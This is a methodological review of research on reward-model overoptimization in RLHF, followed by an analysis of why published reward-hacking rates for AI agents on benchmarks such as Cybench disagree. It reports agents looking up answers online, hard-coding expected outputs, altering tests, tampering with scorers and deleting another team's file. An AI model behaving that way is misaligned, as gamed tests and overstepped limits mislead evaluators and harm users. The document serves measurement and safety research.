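| Gold reward rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues | Reproduced in shape, several times |
| Two equations for the gold curve | Gao and colleagues | One fits later data, but no better than a rival; coefficients not tested |
| Larger proxies give more gold reward | Gao and colleagues | Reproduced in shape |
| More comparisons give more gold reward | Gao and colleagues | Reproduced in shape |
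| Peak gain grows with √(log *M*) | Aouad and colleagues | Not tested by others |
| Policy size hardly affects overoptimization | Gao and colleagues | Not properly tested |
| Ensembles nearly eliminate overoptimization | Coste and colleagues | Improvement reproduced, elimination not |

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall under both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. They say in a footnote that the results looked similar on prompts from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a model answered questions by browsing the web.

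Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. For best-of-*n* they varied the proxy's size and the number of comparisons, and averaged over five seeds. For PPO they varied only the number of comparisons and averaged over three runs. The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, although for best-of-*n* they relied on noisy labels to bring out the fall. They call the reproduction qualitative and give no fitted coefficients. Ahmed and colleagues then found the same curve with a different model family, OPT, when they ran PPO for 15 epochs against a single proxy.

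All of these experiments used a gold model to label the training data. *Helping or Herding?* is more informative about real training because its proxies learned from human preferences. The researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning, then scored them with a larger reward model trained on the same human data. When a policy was trained against a single proxy, that score often fell while the training objective kept improving. The researchers also had PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the preference data, compare the trained policies' responses with the starting policy's. *Helping or Herding?* reports more declines in PaLM 2's comparisons than in the larger reward model's scores, as one would expect if the larger model shared some of the proxies' errors.

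The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC. With all three, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In one version of their plots, each point is a separate model after a full pass through the data, so a single run becoming unstable late in training can't explain the rise and fall. They found similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was a partial exception, showing little or no decline when trained with IPO.

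Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeatedly collecting new comparisons eliminates overoptimization. It shrank over four rounds, with most methods gaining little after the third, but a small amount remained with every method they tried. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

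These studies are less independent than their number suggests. Coste's and Wolf's groups used the same gold model and the same source of prompts, and Robert Kirk is an author of both papers. Rafael Rafailov is an author of both the DPO and OPT studies, and the OPT study used the same Alpaca instructions as Coste's group. Even so, the fall has now appeared with human judges, language-model judges and several families of reward model, and it is the best-supported result in this literature. The location of the peak is less well established, because each study measures it on its own KL scale.

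### Two equations for the gold curve

Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain with one equation for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and can differ between proxies. Roughly, α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly errors offset it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

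| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *d* at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-*n*. That is where the maximum occurs, not how high it is.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* equation when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or 10 nats. The new points fell close to the predicted curve, which is better evidence for the equation than a good fit to data they already had. However, the curve is a parabola in *d*, and drawing 60 times as many samples increased *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%.

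For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the equation to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. This tests the coefficients, but the researchers had already seen curves of this kind when they chose the form of the equation.

The logarithmic equation also has a known defect. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it must be wrong for very small *d*. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, in standard deviations of gold reward, it exceeds the $\sqrt{2K}$ ceiling only below about 0.0003 nats, so the defect does little harm in practice. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which fixes the slope, but the result extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried

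$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d^{\gamma}),$$

which needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ. Since $d^\gamma$ is close to $1+\gamma\log d$ when γ is small, this is nearly the logarithmic equation again. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-*n* equation. The two laws are therefore less different than they look: they are near opposite ends of one family.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic and quadratic equations are hard to tell apart with other data. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic equation to their win rates and found that it had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But they add that a quadratic in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the logarithmic equation. Gao and colleagues had used that quadratic for best-of-*n*. The later data therefore support plotting performance against *d*, but they don't show that the logarithmic equation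 fits better than the quadratic in *d*.

Their coefficients also couldn't match the originals, because the vertical axis is a win rate against the dataset's summaries. A win rate can't exceed 100%, and it starts above zero unless the reference policy loses every comparison, whereas both equations start at zero.

Surveys tend to state the result more broadly than the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues write that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with optimization and follows "predictable functional forms", but Gao and colleagues' equations describe only the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy reward but could not get a satisfactory fit, so they have no equation for the gap.

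### What the coefficients measure

For best-of-*n*, α is measured in gold reward per square root of a nat and β in gold reward per nat. For reinforcement learning, both are measured in gold reward per square root of a nat. Halving every gold score halves both coefficients, so comparing them between studies requires the same gold reward scale and the same method of estimating KL divergence.

The logarithm causes a further complication. Suppose one team measures KL divergence in nats and another in bits, where 1 nat is 1.44 bits. The second team's *d* is 1.20 times as large. Substituting this into the best-of-*n* equation multiplies α by 0.83 and β by 0.69, which is an ordinary change of units. In the logarithmic equation, the conversion also adds a constant inside the brackets, and that constant becomes part of α:

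$$\beta_{\text{bits}}=0.83\,\beta,\qquad \alpha_{\text{bits}}=0.83\,(\alpha+0.18\,\beta).$$

The new α depends on the old β because changing the unit moves the point on the curve where *d* = 1. Log *d* is zero at that point, so α is the height of the curve there. The point is at 1 nat for the first team and 0.69 nats for the second.

The choice of unit affects one of the 2022 findings. Gao and colleagues report that, for reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant for proxies of all sizes and let only β vary, so all their fitted curves have the same height at 1 nat. If two proxies both have α = 0.6 in nats, but one has β = 0.2 and the other β = 0.3, their α values in bits are 0.530 and 0.545. The difference is small, perhaps too small to notice in noisy data, but a constant α can't be a law of nature if it holds in only one unit. It is better read as an observation that proxies of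 every size start out about equally useful.

Small errors in the coefficients also matter much more in the logarithmic equation, which peaks at a KL divergence of $e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}$. If α/β is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. If the ratio is 10% lower, the peak is at 30 nats, and if the ratio is 10% higher, the peak is at 99. For best-of-*n*, the same 10% error moves the peak by only about 20%. Two groups could therefore agree closely on both coefficients of a reinforcement learning curve and disagree by a factor of three on when to stop.

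Gao and colleagues drew one prediction from their equation that others could test. Suppose developers split a run into *k* rounds, retrain the proxy after each, and cover a distance of *d*/*k* per round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Four rounds should thus add 1.39β*d* to the result of one. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds but did not test this. In their most successful variant, the policy returns to its starting point after each round, so the distances don't accumulate. In the variant that continued from the latest policy, each round lasted a full 6,000 steps instead of covering a quarter of the distance. That variant did badly, as the equation would predict if every round ran well past its peak.

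### Larger proxies

Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the number of comparisons fixed and found that the gold reward peaked higher with larger proxy reward models. They also found that the best-of-*n* coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their parameter count.

Larger proxies have performed better in every later test. Coste and colleagues found this trend across their three proxy sizes, and Wolf and colleagues found that proxies based on Pythia 160M consistently outperformed those based on Pythia 70M. Neither group fitted coefficients to size, and two or three sizes would not be enough to distinguish a logarithmic trend from, say, a power law with a small exponent. A developer can rely on a larger proxy to help, other things being equal, but has no tested formula for how much.

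### More comparisons

More training data also raised the gold reward in 2022, but Gao and colleagues report that α and β changed less cleanly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A proxy that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.693, and theirs had a loss of 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons. The proxies needed new data rather than more training steps, since four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

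This threshold is probably a feature of their set-up. Larger proxies didn't cross it much earlier, and they say this contradicts other results inside OpenAI. Wolf and colleagues used only 1,000 comparisons in their first round, and their proxies seem to have learned enough to improve the policy before its gold score collapsed. A smooth curve fits Aouad and colleagues' results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

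That curve, $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ for *M* comparisons, is the first explicit law for the effect of data. They compared it with formulas using log *M*, $\sqrt{M}$ and *M* itself, both for best-of-*n* and for "tilting", which reweights a pool of responses by $e^{r/\lambda}$ to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The table gives the share of variance that the two closest formulas explain in some of their settings.

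| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log *M*) | log *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The formulas with $\sqrt{M}$ and *M* do much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571 in the first row, so the experiment establishes that returns diminish roughly logarithmically. The evidence for the square root is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, log *M* does almost as well when labels are clean and slightly better when they are noisy, and a significance test finds no difference. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, the test favours the square root.

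The two formulas are hard to distinguish because they have nearly the same shape over this range. As *M* goes from 600 to 300,000, log *M* goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and a straight line in log *M* fits the square root of log *M* with an R² of about 0.998. Each fit uses ten proxies. Larger datasets wouldn't help much. If both formulas matched at the two ends of the range, then at 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset, log *M* would predict a total rise 1.74 times as large as the one observed, and the square root would predict one 1.59 times as large. Few groups could afford the experiment, and the difference might still be within the noise.

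The fitted formula also differs from the theory in where it places the constant. The theoretical ceiling contains log(1 + 2*pM*) under a square root, and for large *M* this is log *M* plus a constant, whereas the fitted formula has its constant *a* outside the root. Fitting $a+b\sqrt{\log M+c}$ would be closer to the theory and would cover both competing formulas, since *c* = 0 gives the square root and a very large *c* gives a curve that is nearly linear in log *M*. Estimating *c* with a margin of error would show the uncertainty better than choosing between two fixed formulas.

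This is consistent with the irregular 2022 result. Gao and colleagues looked for a pattern in α and β separately, while Aouad and colleagues looked at the peak, which for best-of-*n* is α²/(4β). Two noisy coefficients can vary together so that the peak stays regular. So far, the evidence for the square-root law comes from one gold model, one policy and one family of proxies.

### Policy size

The claim that larger policies don't overoptimize more rests on two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized both against a 12-million-parameter proxy and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. They had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, and they listed the small number of policy sizes among the study's limitations.

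Later work has relied on the finding more than the evidence supports. Wolf and colleagues cite it to justify using a policy of 410 million parameters, a third the size of the smaller policy originally tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects reported trends between model size and various safety problems, and its entry for policy size still lists the two sizes from 2022.

Canale also lists an apparent counterexample. Using DPO and similar methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter policy reached much higher KL divergences than a 6.9-billion-parameter one under the same settings, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. But in these methods the policy's own log-ratios serve as the proxy, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, and researchers agree that smaller proxies are easier to overoptimize. The experiment therefore can't show whether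 policy size or proxy size caused the difference. Çağatan and Akgün tested three policy sizes and found that the middle one did worst, but they used an entropy bonus and only one seed per configuration.

A proper test would optimize four or five policies of different sizes against one fixed proxy, with several seeds for each. The experiment is easy by current standards, and it matters because the policies developers train today are far larger than 6 billion parameters.

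### Do ensembles eliminate overoptimization?

Two papers from late 2023 on ensembles of reward models have more similar results than their wording suggests. According to one title, ensembles "help mitigate" overoptimization, and that paper's abstract uses the stronger phrase "practically eliminates". According to the other title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling, within the range they searched. Averaging the ensemble's five scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, even the conservative ensembles overoptimized somewhat, and preventing a decline also required a small penalty. The evidence that ensembles improve on single proxies is solid. With PPO and noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat single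 proxies on 59% to 63% of prompts at all three proxy sizes.

*Helping or Herding?* also reports that ensembles help. On Reddit summaries with *n* = 64, the policy that used the average of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 85.3% for single reward models. Its best-of-*n* experiments stop at 3.2 nats and do not conflict with the other paper. The two papers disagree about reinforcement learning, where the scores of some ensemble policies fell and the researchers found five behaviors that ensembles did not prevent. On the dialogue task, for example, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied far more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policies wrote shorter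 summaries with fewer numbers.

Ensemble diversity does not explain why the two papers reached different conclusions. Coste's ensembles consisted of copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned with different seeds. *Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles of that kind too, but also built more diverse ones by pretraining five models from scratch, at three sizes. The more diverse ensembles did better, so if diversity explained the disagreement, *Helping or Herding?* should have reached the more optimistic conclusion, but it reached the less optimistic one.

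The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. Coste's gold model also supplied the training labels, so if all five proxies learn from those labels to reward lists, the gold model rewards lists too, and the policy isn't penalized for using them. With human labels, all five proxies can learn to reward a feature that people liked only in moderation, or one that merely coincided with what they liked. An ensemble that penalizes disagreement can't correct this error, because its members agree. The random noise that Coste's group added instead made the members disagree much more from the start, and an ensemble can detect that kind of error.

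Training length probably contributed as well. *Helping or Herding?* trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty coefficient, while Coste's group mostly followed single runs for 3,000 steps. *Helping or Herding?* points out that a policy partway through a run may not be the best available at its KL divergence. Such a policy may also not have found the best exploits yet, though neither paper tests that.

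The two groups also counted different things as failure. Coste and colleagues defined overoptimization as a fall in the average gold score, while the other group looked at the text. A policy can pass the first test and fail the second, and Coste's published samples contain an example. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the PPO policy trained with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble compares it to a library and then repeats "access the data quickly and easily" four times in a few sentences. The paper describes the samples from conservative ensembles as strong, and this one is better than the single proxy's answer, but a reader looking for repetition would have marked it down.

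Later tests mostly support the modest claim. Ahmed and colleagues compared an ensemble of three complete reward models with one of three small output layers on a shared network, taking the lowest of the three scores in each case. The two performed about equally well, and the shared version beat a single proxy. They used three members, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from more. But Coste and colleagues had reported that four members did noticeably better than three, with little change from four to five, so the comparison may understate what a full ensemble can do.

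*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging several specialized reward models into one, cites a different finding from later work, that ensembles made with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each member, prevent reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their output layers. It also cites work that stresses diversity. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO training against a worst-case ensemble led to overoptimization. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the proxies from successive rounds, the result was no better than using the latest proxy alone, although combining proxies helped more when each one was larger.

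There is good evidence that reward model ensembles usually reduce overoptimization. The claim that they eliminate it has not been reproduced outside the conditions of the original experiment, and they probably won't eliminate it when all the members learn the same mistake.

### Seeds, prompts and code

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a proxy reward model's random seed sets only the initial weights of its output layer and the order of its training data. Yet when they optimized against each of the five proxies separately, some were overoptimized and others weren't. Validation loss didn't predict which ones would be, since the proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

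*Helping or Herding?* also shows, on a larger scale, that reward models with similar validation accuracy can rank responses differently. It used 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary validation data for the two preference tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them.

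Gao and colleagues had suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Both results can be true. Most points in the 2022 comparison were averages over several seeds, and the proxies ranged widely in size and data. Loss can predict the average robustness of a type of proxy and still fail to predict which individual proxy will go wrong, which matters to a developer who trains against only one or a few.

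Averaging over seeds can also produce a curve that no seed follows. Suppose the gold reward rises to 1.0 with all five proxies, then stays there with four of them but falls to −1.0 with the fifth. The average falls to 0.6, which looks like mild overoptimization in general, although the reward collapsed with only one proxy. The average curve can also peak far from the midpoint of the individual peaks. If two seeds follow the best-of-*n* equation with α = 1, one with β = 1/6 and the other with β = 1/2, they peak at 9 nats and 1 nat. Their average follows the same equation but peaks at 2.25 nats, not at the midpoint of 5.

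The method of averaging matters when KL divergence grows faster in some seeds than in others. Wolf and colleagues grouped the measurements from all their seeds by KL divergence before averaging. A run that never reaches 200 nats contributes nothing to the average there, so the right-hand end of the curve describes only the runs that diverged the most. Their plots of individual seeds show that some overoptimized badly and never recovered. Coste's group averaged the results of five single proxies but built only one ensemble from them in each setting, so their results don't show how much a second ensemble would have differed.

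Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth only when averaged over prompts, so their equations describe a population of prompts. A different mix of prompts could give different coefficients, even with the same models.

Most researchers cannot exactly replicate the 2022 numbers because OpenAI's GPT-3 models are closed. The later work is easier to build on because Coste and colleagues and Wolf's group used public models and data, and *Helping or Herding?* released all 15 of its pretrained models. Wolf and colleagues report that running one seed through all four rounds takes about 35 hours on a single A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Eight seeds of one configuration therefore take about 420 hours including scoring, which is feasible for a university group.

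## Why reward hacking rates for AI agents disagree

Studies of AI agents count hacks and report an exploit rate instead of drawing an overoptimization curve, so reward scales and KL divergence don't affect their results. Published rates for a single benchmark still differ by a factor of more than 100. Researchers differ in what they count as a hack, what they divide that count by, how they find hacks, which tasks they set and what they tell the agent beforehand.

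### Three rates for one benchmark

Cybench is a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges from past hacking competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing files. Competitors have posted many of the solutions online, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that agents had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. In April 2026, Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues put the figure at 3.4% of successful runs in their Meerkat study. In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, mostly at the company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs and concluded in *Every Model Cheats* that earlier audits had badly underestimated the problem.

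The rates differ partly because the studies use different denominators. CAISI divided by all its logs, including failures, while the other two groups divided by successes. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench tasks, for 506 attempts. The agents passed 210 times, and the audit found cheating in 78 of those passes and in 89 of the failures. The cheating rate from these runs is therefore 37% of passes, 33% of all attempts, or 15% of all attempts if only passes with cheating are counted.

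| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 78 passes with cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| 78 passes with cheating | 506 attempts | 15.4% |
| 167 attempts with cheating, passed or failed | 506 attempts | 33.0% |

CAISI's 0.3% is comparable to the 15.4% figure. Using the same denominator reduces the gap between the two groups from a factor of about 124 to about 51. It doesn't change the gap with Meerkat, because both groups already divided by the number of passes and still differ by a factor of 11.

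The choice of models accounts for more of the disagreement. CAISI found only four cheated solutions on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in an estimated 1,300 logs. The logs came from at least eleven models, most of which never succeeded by cheating, so averaging over all of them lowers the rate. If eleven models had equal shares of the logs, GPT-5's own rate would be about 2.5%, eight times the average. Averaging also lowers the rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by gaming the tests, a rate of 1.0%, but the published figure is 0.2% because it covers five models.

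DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model named in both studies, and neither group found it succeeding by cheating. That is weak evidence of agreement, because the model passed no tasks in the 2026 baseline. The newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 passed by cheating in 11 of 23 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 4, and Qwen3 Coder Next in none.

On these assumptions, the factor of 124 splits into factors of about 8 for averaging in other models, 2.4 for the denominator and 6 for everything else. The factor of 6 includes any real difference between GPT-5 and newer models, as well as the effect of the agents' tools. CAISI's agents went online through general coding tools, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs a dedicated web search. They also used only tasks of medium difficulty.

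The audits also used different criteria. CAISI's reviewers confirmed each case in which cheating had produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the run contained any sign of cheating, including a web search that named the competition, whether or not the search turned up an answer. Some of their 78 cheated passes may therefore be runs in which the agent looked for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the task honestly. Cases that CAISI missed probably don't explain much of the gap, because its review would have had to miss 98% of the cheated solutions to turn 15.4% into 0.3%.

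A second run suggests that many cheated passes didn't depend on cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated all the tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately. Among the 21 models with valid results both times, total passes went from 205 to 204, while passes with signs of cheating fell from 75 to 30. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the first run, 8 of them without signs of cheating, and 20 in the second, all without signs of cheating. Unless the instruction made its cheating harder to spot, the model could evidently solve most of these tasks honestly, even though the paper describes its first score as inflated 2.4 times. The 37.1% is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence of how far the scores overstate their ability.

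### What an instruction changes

Kouremetis and colleagues compared two instructions with a baseline that had neither. The standard instruction was to solve the task legitimately and not look for the answer. The severe instruction listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
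| Attempts that passed with cheating | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Passes with cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The tasks, tools and audit stayed the same, and so did the models, apart from one invalid run under the standard instruction. A few sentences in the prompt therefore cut the cheating rate by about three quarters. The final 5.9% (11 of 185 passes) is statistically hard to distinguish from Meerkat's 16 of 464. A difference in prompts could therefore account for most of the elevenfold gap, though this doesn't prove that Meerkat's agents had similar instructions.

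Instructions can also reverse a ranking. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest reward hacking rate, 65.2% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for Grok 4.20. Under the severe instruction, Claude's rate fell to 0%, while Grok's fell only to 43.5%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its agents cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's reward hacking rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the same model's rate was 56.5% with no instruction, 30.4% with a standard instruction and 8.7% with a severe one. When both groups give their agents rules, their results are in the same range, even though the tasks differ.

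The measured effect of an instruction depends on which behaviour researchers count. Under the severe instruction, attempts to look up solutions online fell from 31.8% of runs to 4.9%, while searches for answers in the test environment rose from 3.0% to 4.0%, a difference of five runs that could be due to chance. Counting only the online attempts would overstate the improvement, and counting only the searches in the test environment would show none.

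Changes in individual models are even less certain, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs could differ by about 4 tasks out of 23. Kouremetis (2026) wrote in the company's blog version of *Every Model Cheats* that the prompts backfired for four models. The paper treats the same increases as indistinguishable from noise, which is the safer reading.

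### What counts as a hack

In the baseline experiment, the agents could search the web and no rule barred them from looking for answers there, but doing so counted as cheating. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the measurement. CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating even if it breaks no stated rule, because it still makes the test misleading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts actions that are outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid, which comes closer to measuring disobedience.

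In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as processing data and analysing logs. The prompt contained no rule about integrity. Software checked each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including using answers left in nearby files and altering the evaluation code. A run can count as an exploit even if its result is correct. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

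In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems along with files containing most of the tests. They counted hard-coding the expected answers or altering the tests as hacking, but put "heuristic solutions", which handle many test cases without solving the general problem, in a separate category. On problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hacked 2.1% of the time and wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time. Its hacking rate would be 22.8% if heuristic solutions counted as hacking.

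Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Claude Code hacked three of the nine (33%), and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hacked four (44%, up from 0.7%). Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding an arbitrary expected output can be reasonable when the rest of the program is correct.

Another approach is to make honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench, by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, changes the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task. CAISI cites it as evidence that some leading models cheat in a majority of cases. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the hacking rate per success is always 100% and only the rate per attempt is informative. No judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but failed attempts to cheat are not counted. These rates also depend heavily on the prompt.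 According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, uses the broadest definition here. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. Under most of the other studies' definitions, that would probably count as careless or harmful rather than as a hack. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

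| Study | What counts | Must the agent break a stated rule? | Do failed attempts count? | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | A solution obtained by cheating | No | No | 0.3% of logs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Looking for existing solutions or for answers in the test environment | No | Yes | 0% to 65.2% of attempts, by model |
| AISI | Out-of-scope or forbidden actions | No, if the action is out of scope | Yes | 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 |
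| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit | No | Yes | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Gabor and colleagues, sound tests | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | No | Yes | 0.7% to 2.1% of problems, by agent |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the task | Yes, since a pass violates the task's specification | No | About 1% to over 85%, by prompt |
| Gray Swan | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Not for every kind | Not stated | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, by model |

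### Tasks and averages

Even with one model and one evaluator, the rate depends on the tasks. Gabor and colleagues note that the research organization METR found that o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. Hamin and Edelman report that agents cheated successfully in 4.8% of CAISI's logs for CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software flaws, and in 0.3% for Cybench. Several models found the same loopholes in a few of CVE-Bench's 15 tasks.

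Closing loopholes lowers the exploit rate without changing the model. When Thaman hardened the task environments, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. An exploit rate therefore describes a model in a particular environment. Gray Swan's highest rate is more than four times Thaman's, but that isn't evidence that agents became more dishonest.

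It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. CAISI notes that they generally did on ImpossibleBench, but AISI and Kouremetis et al. found no clear trend on cybersecurity tasks. Rogero (2026) calls the results mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both results could be right, because a more capable model can honestly solve some tasks that a weaker model could pass only by cheating, but no model can pass an impossible task honestly.

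Averages can hide where the hacking happens. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario, or from one that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. In the second case, fixing that one scenario would bring the rate to zero.

Counting incidents instead of runs raises the figure again. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. Of these, 80 contained more than one independent exploit, which brought the total to 419 exploits, or 92 per 100 runs.

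### Correcting for detector error

Most researchers rely on a language model to read transcripts and flag suspicious runs. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of hacked runs that it flags, and specificity, *Sp*, is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. If the true exploit rate is *p*, the expected share of flagged runs is

$$a=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p).$$

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, applied to 1,000 runs of which 10 are hacks, would flag 9 of the hacks and about 50 of the 990 clean runs. The measured rate would be 5.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about 85% of the flags would be wrong. At a true rate of 30%, the missed hacks and false alarms would nearly cancel out, giving a measured rate of 30.5%.

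*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested two detectors on recorded agent runs. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean runs, a small trained model caught 83% of hacks and a language-model judge caught 71%. The table shows the hack rate each detector would report at different true rates.

| True rate | 90% sensitivity | 83% sensitivity | 71% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
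| 1% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 24.9% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 51.8% | 44.8% |

When hacks are rare, nearly all of the measured rate comes from false alarms, and the detector's sensitivity hardly matters. Missed hacks cause most of the error when hacks are common. Detector errors also shrink the differences between models. The first detector would report true rates of 1% and 2% as 5.9% and 6.7%, so a model that hacks twice as often would look only slightly worse.

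Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p=\frac{a+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

This correction reduces the 5.9% reading (5.85% before rounding) to (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1%. If the detector in the Cybench prompt experiment had these error rates, the 33.0% cheating rate would barely change, but the 8.5% rate under the severe instruction would fall to 4.1%. The instruction would then have cut cheating eightfold instead of fourfold. The real error rates were probably lower, because people resolved the disputed cases and checked flagged ones. But Kouremetis and colleagues didn't test their judge independently beforehand, so readers can't correct its results properly.

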